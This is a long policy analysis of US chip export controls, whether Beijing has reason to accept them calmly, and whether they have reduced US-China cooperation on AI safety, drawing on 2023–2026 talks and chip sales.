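Some American supporters of the chip restrictions also want Washington to negotiate with China on slowing down AI. Their plan depends on Beijing staying fairly calm, which means protesting in the usual way but not retaliating or breaking off other talks. Even if Beijing has good reason to respond this way, it may not, because a government can misjudge its interests or resent a measure too much to act on them. It can also stay calm for unrelated reasons, as Beijing seems to have done in November 2026 to protect the trade truce.

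### Who argues for calm

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has offered the fullest plan of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summed up his advice on China as seeking coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

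People who share this view mostly address Americans. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Written answers from a June 2025 hearing, published by U.S. Congress (2025), list stronger export controls first among ways to advance international norms on AI. Both sources give reasons for Washington to keep the restrictions, but neither gives Beijing a reason to accept them.

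A case for calm that might persuade Beijing is therefore a reconstruction. Its premises come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion:

1. A state may refuse to sell strategic goods. Amodei takes this for granted when he compares selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).
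2. The restrictions leave most trade alone. US officials have said so since 2022, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, repeated in November 2026 that Washington wants to "de-risk" and not to decouple (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). It is a reconstruction to add that Beijing therefore loses little.
3. Beijing wants its companies off US chips anyway. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, holds a version of this. He thinks strict controls would hardly add to a drive for self-sufficiency that China will continue regardless.
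4. Retaliation would cost China more than the restrictions do. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero comes close when she warns that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, but the general comparison is a reconstruction.
5. A slower AI race would make China safer too. The campaign group PauseAI expects China to want a treaty that reliably stops everyone, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes it. PauseAI is talking about a mutual pause, so the link to chip restrictions is again a reconstruction.

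### The right to refuse a sale

Beijing can hardly deny that a state may withhold strategic goods, because it does so itself. It has restricted exports of gallium, rare earths and now certain robots, citing national security as Washington does.

The best objection is that Washington also limits other countries' trade with China. SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that MOFCOM made this complaint about Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington governs the American companies whose exports it refuses, but it doesn't govern a Taiwanese foundry that wants to make a Chinese designer's chip or a Malaysian data centre that wants a Chinese customer.

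In October 2025, China undermined most of its argument against US controls on foreign-made goods by claiming similar powers over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. It had spent years preparing its own rules, which a government that thought such rules wrong in principle would not have done.

So the premise is sound, but it only weakly supports the conclusion. If the US is entitled to withhold its chips, Beijing has less reason to feel wronged, but it has just as much reason to want the chips and may be equally entitled to withhold minerals until it gets them.

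### How much the restrictions touch

The restricted trade is modest in money terms. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue before Washington tightened its rules, and Jensen Huang has estimated the whole Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Most phones, cars, clothes and ordinary chips are traded across the Pacific without an AI licence.

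Money is a poor measure here, though. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the restrictions are about advanced AI, not semiconductors. It estimates that OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4. If those were A100s, as most outsiders believe, their combined TPP was about 125 million (25,000 × 4,990). A Chinese company renting up to the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million would have less than a tenth of that computing power, and would take roughly ten times as long to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. CSIS also cites estimates that a leading model could need millions of chips by 2030, so if BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, it will become more restrictive every year.

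American leaders have themselves said that much depends on who leads in AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei called the export controls "even more existentially important" than before. A Chinese official who reads these statements would be careless to treat falling behind permanently as a small loss.

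Supporters of the restrictions who want Beijing to accept them calmly are in an awkward position, because Beijing has good reason to fight for the chips if a lead in AI decides national power. Beijing can afford to be calm if it doesn't, but Washington then has less reason to restrict the chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, leans toward the view that a lead isn't decisive. He asks how a marginal advantage in the best models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

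The evidence so far suggests that China is not far behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips aren't a permanent chokepoint, since better algorithms and model designs let developers get more out of the chips they have. This is a fair reply to the fear of permanent inferiority, but it assumes that a six-month lag won't matter more in the future than it does now. Amodei believes that AI systems are beginning to speed up the development of their successors. If he is right, a country that is half a year ahead might pull away.

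The other problem with the premise is that the restrictions keep growing, from chips and machines in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026. In September 2025 MOFCOM called the rule on subsidiaries another typical case of Washington stretching the concept of national security, according to BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025). Even if the current restrictions affect little trade, Beijing has to guess what they will cover in five years.

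Washington can answer that it has also loosened restrictions, including those on the H20 and H200. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips need no further limits, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But he can't promise that Congress won't add more. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, ten months before BIS wrote its rule, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* notes. Washington also hasn't loosened restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which matters most to a country that wants to make its own chips.

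### How Beijing turned down the H20 and the H200

The strongest evidence for calm is that Beijing has repeatedly refused chips that Washington was willing to sell.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before Washington restricted the chip. When Washington moved to allow sales again in July, Beijing began to discourage buyers. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August the press reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's boast about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had insulted Chinese leaders, so pride may have played a part. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another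 Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's accounts show no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July, and about $50 million of H20 sales in total in the quarter to October.

The H200 is a much better chip, and Beijing hesitated longer over it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* describes what happened after Trump approved sales in December 2025:

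- Beijing called an emergency meeting with the largest Chinese technology companies to find out how many H200s they wanted. Nvidia was reportedly preparing 82,000 chips within two weeks.
- About a month later, the government told the companies to pause their purchases while it made up its mind.
- It then limited purchases to "special circumstances", which seemed to mean university research laboratories.
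- Huang travelled to China in late January 2026 and went home without an approval.

A US Commerce Department official told Congress in February that China had bought no H200s, according to The Indian Express' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*. Washington was also an obstacle then, since BIS had approved no exports, but it removed much of that obstacle in the spring. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested, Associated Press reports. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Reuters reported on 14 May that no H200s had arrived.

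Nvidia later made what it called "limited shipments", and said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders". Lutnick had told the Senate in April that the Chinese government wouldn't let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Both men had a motive to blame Beijing, since their administration had drawn criticism for approving the sales. One source told Reuters that Chinese companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, but that changes on the American side had partly prompted the guidance. US licences also came with heavy conditions. Beijing's reluctance was probably the main cause of the low sales, but not the only one.

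By refusing the chips, China gave up a lot of computing power. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and says that even China's best chips lag behind foreign ones. BIS had approved more H200-class chips in five months than Huawei was expected to make of its best chip in all of 2026, and Beijing was willing to leave most of them unbought. It would therefore be odd for Beijing to treat an American ban on chips up to the level of the H200 as a serious injury.

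### Why refusing a chip differs from being denied it

A ban on H200 sales would matter to China even if it was not buying any. As long as Washington allows the sales, Beijing can turn the chips down this year and buy them next year if Huawei's chips fall short. A ban takes that choice away, and would hurt most when Chinese chip factories were doing worst.

A buyer can also refuse chips for some uses and accept them for others. According to Bresnick, Chinese officials have told data centres to get more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers, and have told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference. At the same time, officials were considering H200s for advanced research and development. Bresnick sees this as an attempt to get the benefits of both, and China does seem to be trying to keep American chips for the work that Chinese chips do badly while guaranteeing Huawei customers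 for the rest.

Beijing's treatment of rented chips supports his reading. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing doesn't seem to have discouraged this as it discouraged the H20. Renting abroad gives a Chinese company computing power without taking a sale from Huawei at home. The November 2026 rule targeted this kind of access, which Beijing had tolerated, so Beijing's coolness towards the H200 shows little about how much it minds the rule. It shows even less about how much Beijing minds the restrictions on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or advanced lithography machines, which it has had no chance to refuse.

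One reason Beijing doesn't want to rely on American chips is that Washington might cut them off again. To that extent, its refusal is a result of the restrictions and can't prove that they do no harm. Bresnick replies that the plan to stop relying on American chips is older than the restrictions, since China's leaders identified chips as a weakness over a decade ago, and that a temporary pause in the controls wouldn't change their minds. He is probably right that a pause wouldn't change their minds now. Selling older chips would therefore gain Washington little trust, but Beijing may still care about losing the newest ones.

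### Whether retaliation costs more than the restrictions

Whether retaliation would hurt China more than the restrictions do depends on the kind of retaliation. Measures that would put real pressure on Washington, such as rare-earth controls on the scale of October 2025, could end the trade truce and bring on tariffs that hurt far more Chinese companies than a shortage of AI chips does. A symbolic measure, such as blacklisting an American defence company that sells nothing in China, would do China almost no harm.

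The harm from the restrictions is harder to estimate. Written answers published by the U.S. Congress say DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, admitted that Chinese developers need up to four times as much computing power to match American ones. The answers argue for stronger controls, so a figure that makes the controls look effective was a natural choice. If it is roughly right, the restrictions leave Chinese companies with slower models and bigger electricity bills, which is serious but bearable. A growing gap in AI might eventually hurt China more than a tariff, which would hurt sooner, but Beijing can't know in advance which loss will be greater.

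Staying calm could also hurt Beijing if it encouraged Washington to go further, and Beijing has some reason to think it would. Beijing did little for months after October 2022, and BIS tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 Beijing restricted rare-earth exports, and Washington gave way on chip-design software and then on the Affiliates Rule. Bresnick thinks the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a détente. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that Washington now "has to tread carefully", NDTV reports. Until the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration had put off a crackdown on chip smuggling through Southeast Asia and sanctions on Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models.

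One reply is that Beijing gets most of this benefit from being able to retaliate, without retaliating every time. If Washington believes that China would cut off rare earths over a ban on chipmaking equipment, Beijing can stay calm about lesser restrictions. But threats eventually stop working if a government never carries them out, and MOFCOM threatened countermeasures to the November rule but had taken none by early December.

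The other reply is that Washington's restrictions have a lot to do with American politics. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributes the November rule to the scandal around Huang, according to VOA. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blames domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. If they are right, Beijing's calm didn't invite the rule, and a tougher stance might not have prevented it. Staying calm would then be less dangerous than it looks, but also less useful, because an administration busy with its own quarrels wouldn't reward Beijing for good behaviour.

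### Whether a slower race would make China safer

Amodei's reason for slowing down applies to China as much as to anyone. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a badly controlled swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, and that would affect Chinese computers too. If more time for safety research makes this less likely, people in China also benefit.

Chip restrictions directly slow only China, so they slow the whole race only if the US uses its lead to slow down as well. Amodei has long argued that a lead makes this easier. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that fear of a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the US and China being equally matched. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more detailed version, in which each step in AI takes several times more computing power than the last. If each step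 took twice as much, a country with 16 times its rival's computing power would be four steps ahead (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). If it gave up half of that power to slow down, it would still have eight times as much and be three steps ahead. A chip shortage in China therefore makes it easier for the US to slow down and still stay ahead.

The same article concludes that the US might not need an agreement with China to regulate its AI companies. If the US can slow down on its own, China gets the safety benefit however it reacts to the restrictions, which weakens the argument that Beijing should stay calm in exchange for that benefit.

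Beijing also has no way to check that Washington would use a lead with restraint. American supporters of a slowdown worry about verifying China's compliance, as Amodei does, but China has the same problem with American compliance, and it is the weaker party. At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

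Trump has given Beijing little reason for trust. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. It also quotes Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security. Someone who fears American power more than AI accidents may prefer a fast race that China might win to a slower one that leaves the US well ahead.

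Supporters of the restrictions can reply that China wouldn't be able to check American intentions in an equal race either, and would face a higher risk of accidents. That is true, but an equal rival can at least respond in kind if the other side breaks its word. The premise is therefore strongest for a mutual slowdown with inspections, as PauseAI proposes, and weakest for one in which Beijing has to trust the leading country.

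### Will Beijing be persuaded?

Beijing rejected Amodei's plan within two days. MOFCOM called his essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who points out that the ministry treated one executive's blog post like White House policy. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the most substantial objection, that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting them.

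Some Westerners doubt the plan for similar reasons. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't agree to a slowdown that keeps it in second place permanently. They conclude that the US should be ready to use the "threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling in exchange for a slower pace. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Lorenzo Falcucci says that the case for export controls may be sound, but that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

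Amodei doesn't promise that Beijing will cooperate either, and proposes coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". Beijing can reject the argument for calm and still behave calmly for a while. Despite the angry statements of mid-September, it agreed to official talks on AI before the month was over.

### What would have to be true

Beijing would do best to accept the restrictions calmly if China's lag behind the US in AI stayed near the present six or seven months, or if a longer lag didn't matter much. Nobody can be sure of either while companies are using AI to develop AI. Beijing has less to fear if Chinese developers keep finding ways around the chip shortage, as they have so far.

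The restrictions would also have to stop roughly where they are. Beijing can do without the H200, which it mostly refused to buy, and can perhaps manage with less rented computing power. Staying calm would be much harder if a ban kept Chinese factories from making AI chips, because Beijing is willing to do without American chips on the assumption that it can replace them. Even if Beijing didn't use its rare-earth controls, Washington would also have to keep taking the threat of them seriously, and that becomes less likely as the US and its partners find other suppliers.

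Beijing would also need some evidence that the US was using its lead to slow down. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law setting speed limits on AI that improves itself and placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Chinese officials could read such a law and see whether American companies were releasing new models more slowly, but they couldn't see what the US military was doing with the models it already had.

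## Have the restrictions made China less willing to cooperate on AI safety?

Beijing has never publicly cancelled AI talks because of the chip restrictions. Its first official meeting with Washington on AI took place nineteen months after the first controls, and several later agreements came within weeks of a new US measure. So the restrictions did not end cooperation on AI safety. Whether they reduced it is harder to tell, because there were no official AI talks before the controls began in October 2022. The talks have so far produced statements of principle and a plan for an emergency channel, but no rule that would let either side check whether the other was complying. If Beijing is holding back, it may be by limiting what it is willing to do at the talks rather than by refusing to attend.

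### From Woodside to Lima

Xi and Biden agreed to set up government talks on AI when they met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). BIS had tightened the chip rules 29 days earlier, and Xi complained about export controls at the meeting. On 1 November, also after the rules were tightened, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

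The talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the date given in *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*. The Chinese delegation attended even though Washington had a week earlier withdrawn licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei, and Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors, the day the talks began.

Both governments called the meeting constructive, but their accounts differed. The White House said that the discussion was candid, that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety, and that the American delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that its delegation had stated a "stern position" on US restrictions and suppression on AI. American officials had told reporters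 before the meeting that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation.

No second round of talks took place while Biden was in office, but in Lima that November he and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific result of the Biden years, and it required very little of either side, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. When Beijing retaliated against the next US restrictions that December, it did not withdraw the nuclear statement.

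### The talks of 2026

Official talks on AI resumed only with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent spoke of a safety protocol and said the two countries could have such talks because the US was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)).

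The agreement came after Washington had loosened some restrictions. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, one contributor lists the easing of controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips and equipment among the steps that had calmed relations over the previous six months. But the trade truce and the presidential visit are likelier reasons for Beijing's readiness to talk about AI safety than better access to chips. Beijing was refusing to buy the H200 at the time, so it can hardly have agreed to a dialogue in exchange for the chip. The tightening in November is a fairer test of whether the restrictions affect China's willingness to cooperate.

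Preparations took all summer. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side and that Beijing needed about a month to decide which ministries to send. That same month, MOFCOM accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" over the threatened distillation sanctions. As late as 7 September, China's foreign ministry would say only that the two sides were in contact on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

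The first exchange took place on 20 September in New York, during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese account, which mentions the exchange in only one sentence, at the end. Four days later, MOFCOM called it the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

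Xi then met Trump in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. The White House gave much the same account, but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed on the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives November as the deadline for the next meeting.

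### The understanding in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said Washington wanted the Shenzhen meeting to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a direct line for warning of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later BIS published the rule on remote access.

The talks went ahead, and afterwards Bessent announced more than he had promised. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes much further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

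The claim rests on Bessent's account, and no written statement from the talks contains it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xinhua quotes Xi making a broader and vaguer statement, that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese readout doesn't mention limits on military systems. It also asks what human involvement would mean in practice, since a commander could approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike. Xi may well have said what Bessent reports, but Beijing hasn't publicly committed to anything so definite.

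### Did the November round take place?

Another round of the AI dialogue was reportedly due on 27 November, eleven days after the chip rule. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington by withdrawing from AI talks, this was the obvious time to do it.

The date comes from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, which reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had formally confirmed the meeting, were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism, and had discussed the agenda and participants several times in person and online. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, also expected a dialogue in November but did not give an exact date.

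It remains unconfirmed whether the meeting took place, who attended, and whether anyone raised chips. A separate meeting may no longer have been needed, because Bessent had planned to discuss the subject in Shenzhen and the governments could have counted that as their November exchange.

When Beijing suspends talks in protest, it normally says so, since a protest that nobody notices puts no pressure on anyone. It announced the suspensions over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. Its silence in late November is therefore weak evidence against a cancellation over chips, though it is also consistent with a quiet postponement. If the date did slip, the chip rule is not the only possible explanation. On 24 November, Caixin reported, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them with links to Alibaba, and a day later it announced the 20% tariff.

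| Date | AI talks | Nearest US chip measure | Source for the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Agreement at Woodside to start talks | Tighter chip rules, 29 days before | Xinhua |
| 14 May 2024 | First meeting, in Geneva | Two Huawei suppliers lose licences, a week before | *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence* |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Memory and equipment rules, 16 days after | Centrum.cz |
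| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold a new dialogue | H200 sales eased in the months before | Xinhua |
| 20 September 2026 | First exchange, in New York | Threat of sanctions over distillation, in July | China Daily |
| Late September 2026 | Agreement on an incident channel and regular dialogue | Same | The Straits Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Understanding on military AI, according to Bessent | Remote-access rule, three days before | The Straits Times |
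| 27 November 2026 | Next round; unconfirmed | Remote-access rule, eleven days before | UDN |

### Cancelling talks

The simplest way resentment could reduce cooperation is by leading Beijing to walk out of talks. Nothing on the public record shows it doing so over chips, and trade talks continued in the weeks after the November rule. On 19 November MOFCOM said China was deeply concerned about the latest American restrictions and firmly opposed them, but in the same answer it said it hoped to strengthen communication through the new trade council (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). The council's agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, as announced, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

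The 28-month gap between Geneva and New York is harder to interpret. Beijing may have let the talks lapse because they gave it no leverage over the restrictions, and it had little reason to hold another round with a government that wouldn't discuss its main complaint. But the American election, which fell within six months of Geneva, and the new administration's tariff fight with China, which lasted most of 2025, could also have delayed the talks. Xi also agreed to the nuclear statement in the middle of the gap, which he wouldn't have done if Beijing had been boycotting AI as a subject.

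### When would suspending the talks pay?

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Here, Beijing would suspend AI talks to get relief on chips. A simple calculation shows when that makes sense. Suspending pays only if

p × V > L

where p is how much the suspension raises the chance of a US concession, V is what the concession would be worth to Beijing, and L is what Beijing would lose by giving up the talks.

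Suppose, using invented numbers, that relief from the remote-access rule is worth 100 points to Beijing and the AI talks are worth 5. If suspending the talks raises the chance of relief by 2 percentage points, Beijing gains an expected 2 points (0.02 × 100) but loses 5, so it should keep talking.

| Invented case | p | V | L | p × V | Does suspending pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 100 | 5 | 2 | No |
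| Relief is worth twice as much | 2% | 200 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Talks are worth half as much | 2% | 100 | 2.5 | 2 | No |
| Washington is more likely to give way | 10% | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

Changing any one of the three numbers by a factor of more than 2.5 would reverse the starting result. The chance of a US concession, p, is the number most likely to be wrong by that much, so the result depends mainly on it. No US administration has eased a chip restriction to rescue AI talks, so p could be close to zero, in which case suspending talks wouldn't be worthwhile however badly Beijing wants the chips. But Washington eased restrictions on chip-design software in 2025, when its supply of rare earths was at stake. If Trump came to want an AI agreement as much as American carmakers wanted magnets, p could be well above the 5% at which suspending talks becomes worthwhile.

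If Beijing suspended the AI talks, it would risk more than discussions about testing models, which have produced little of value to anyone. The two governments hold the talks inside the trade mechanism, where He Lifeng and Bessent also deal with tariffs and minerals, so a walkout over AI could damage the tariff deal on $30 billion of trade. The same arrangement makes it easier for Beijing to try linking the talks to chip access, since the officials who would ask for chips already meet the officials who could offer them.

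Beijing loses almost nothing by complaining about chips while continuing to take part in talks, so this approach makes sense even if it is very unlikely to work. It also fits the record better than indifference or a boycott.

### Filling the agenda with complaints

There is evidence that complaints about chips have crowded out discussion of AI safety, but it is old. In Geneva, the Chinese side used part of the only meeting to state a stern position against the restrictions, and publicized that it had done so. The White House didn't mention the objection, and how long it took is unknown. It could have been five minutes or half an afternoon.

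Public accounts from 2026 mention no such complaint about chips in connection with the AI talks. China may have shown more restraint, or the accounts may just be too short to include a complaint. The September exchange is described in one sentence, and the Chinese team could have raised chips during the two days of trade talks around it. If it did, the trade mechanism may even have protected the AI conversation by giving China another place to complain.

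Unofficial talks suggest that chip restrictions and AI safety can be kept apart when the participants want to. In late October 2025, in the week of the Busan truce, former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing to discuss the digital economy, including semiconductors (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025)). Two weeks later, a different group met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue on AI and international security. More than thirty people, including the former US defence official Colin Kahl, worked through scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and agree on what "loss of control" means, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. People who don't speak for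 their governments can separate the two subjects more easily, but their agreements aren't binding.

Beijing has similar grievances with the Netherlands, over ASML's machines and Nexperia, yet the two foreign ministers issued a joint statement on 25 November 2026 that covered AI cooperation. They recognised the need for international cooperation on AI, supported multilateral governance of its military uses, and treated semiconductors as a separate matter to keep discussing through existing channels (World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*). This shows that Beijing can separate AI cooperation from chip disputes when it has a reason to, which in this case may have been a wish to draw the Netherlands away from Washington.

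### Sending diplomats instead of engineers

A government can also attend talks and still prevent progress by sending people who can recite positions but can't discuss how to test a model. China's delegation in Geneva included officials from the science, industry and internet authorities, so it had some expertise, but the foreign ministry was in charge. The head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation.

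In 2026 Beijing asked for technical engagement on AI rather than political talks, according to a Quartz report citing a source with knowledge of the plans. A government embittered by the restrictions might be expected to prefer political talks, where it could air its grievance. A less generous reading is that Beijing preferred technical talks because they commit neither side and produce no promises that Washington could cite later. Under either reading, the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing was withholding its experts in protest.

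Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, neither of them a technical specialist, then led the September exchange. He Lifeng far outranks the leader of the Geneva delegation, and officials of his rank can make decisions. But both governments chose their trade negotiators, so Chinese resentment can't explain the lack of technical leadership. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue's first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

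### Distrust of inspections

The restrictions probably do the most harm to verification, which is how each side could check that the other keeps an agreement. The evidence is mostly indirect because the talks haven't reached verification yet.

Any serious limit on AI development would require each government to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for. Disclosing this is dangerous for China while the restrictions last. Arms controllers could use a list of its data centres and suppliers to check whether it was complying, but BIS could use the same list to decide which companies to put on the Entity List next. A foreign chip that Chinese engineers had obtained through Malaysia would be evidence of an export control violation. The United States runs no comparable risk, because China can't cut off its supply of AI chips.

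Some proposals for verification would build checks into chips to show where they are or what kind of work they have done, and these would meet a similar objection. China's internet regulator objected to something like this when it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Beijing would find it awkward to accept a treaty that relied on a feature it had called a security risk.

The incident channel raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory escaped control and broke into an American power company, Beijing might have to describe the system and the computers it ran on to convince Washington that this was an accident. Those computers might include rented American chips. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calling the channel a step in the right direction for such cases. In the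 same Straits Times article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what the text counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. A narrow definition would let both sides keep their secrets but make the channel less useful.

Rival militaries would hesitate to show each other their computing centres even if their countries traded chips freely, so the restrictions aren't the only source of this distrust. But they add a commercial penalty for openness that falls only on China.

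### What Chinese officials and scholars say about chips and cooperation

Beijing's basic text on AI governance links safety to trade restrictions. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip rules. It calls for testing, risk levels and human control, and it also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the global AI supply chain. The text must have been drafted before the October rules came out, but it was clearly aimed at the US restrictions of the previous year. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened an AI conference in Shanghai by proposing a world organisation for AI cooperation, and named the shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI's development. In this view, access to chips is one of the aims of AI governance, so it is a relevant topic for Chinese delegates to raise in governance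 talks.

Some commentators, such as Xiang Ligang in his reply to Amodei, go further and doubt that the two policies can coexist.

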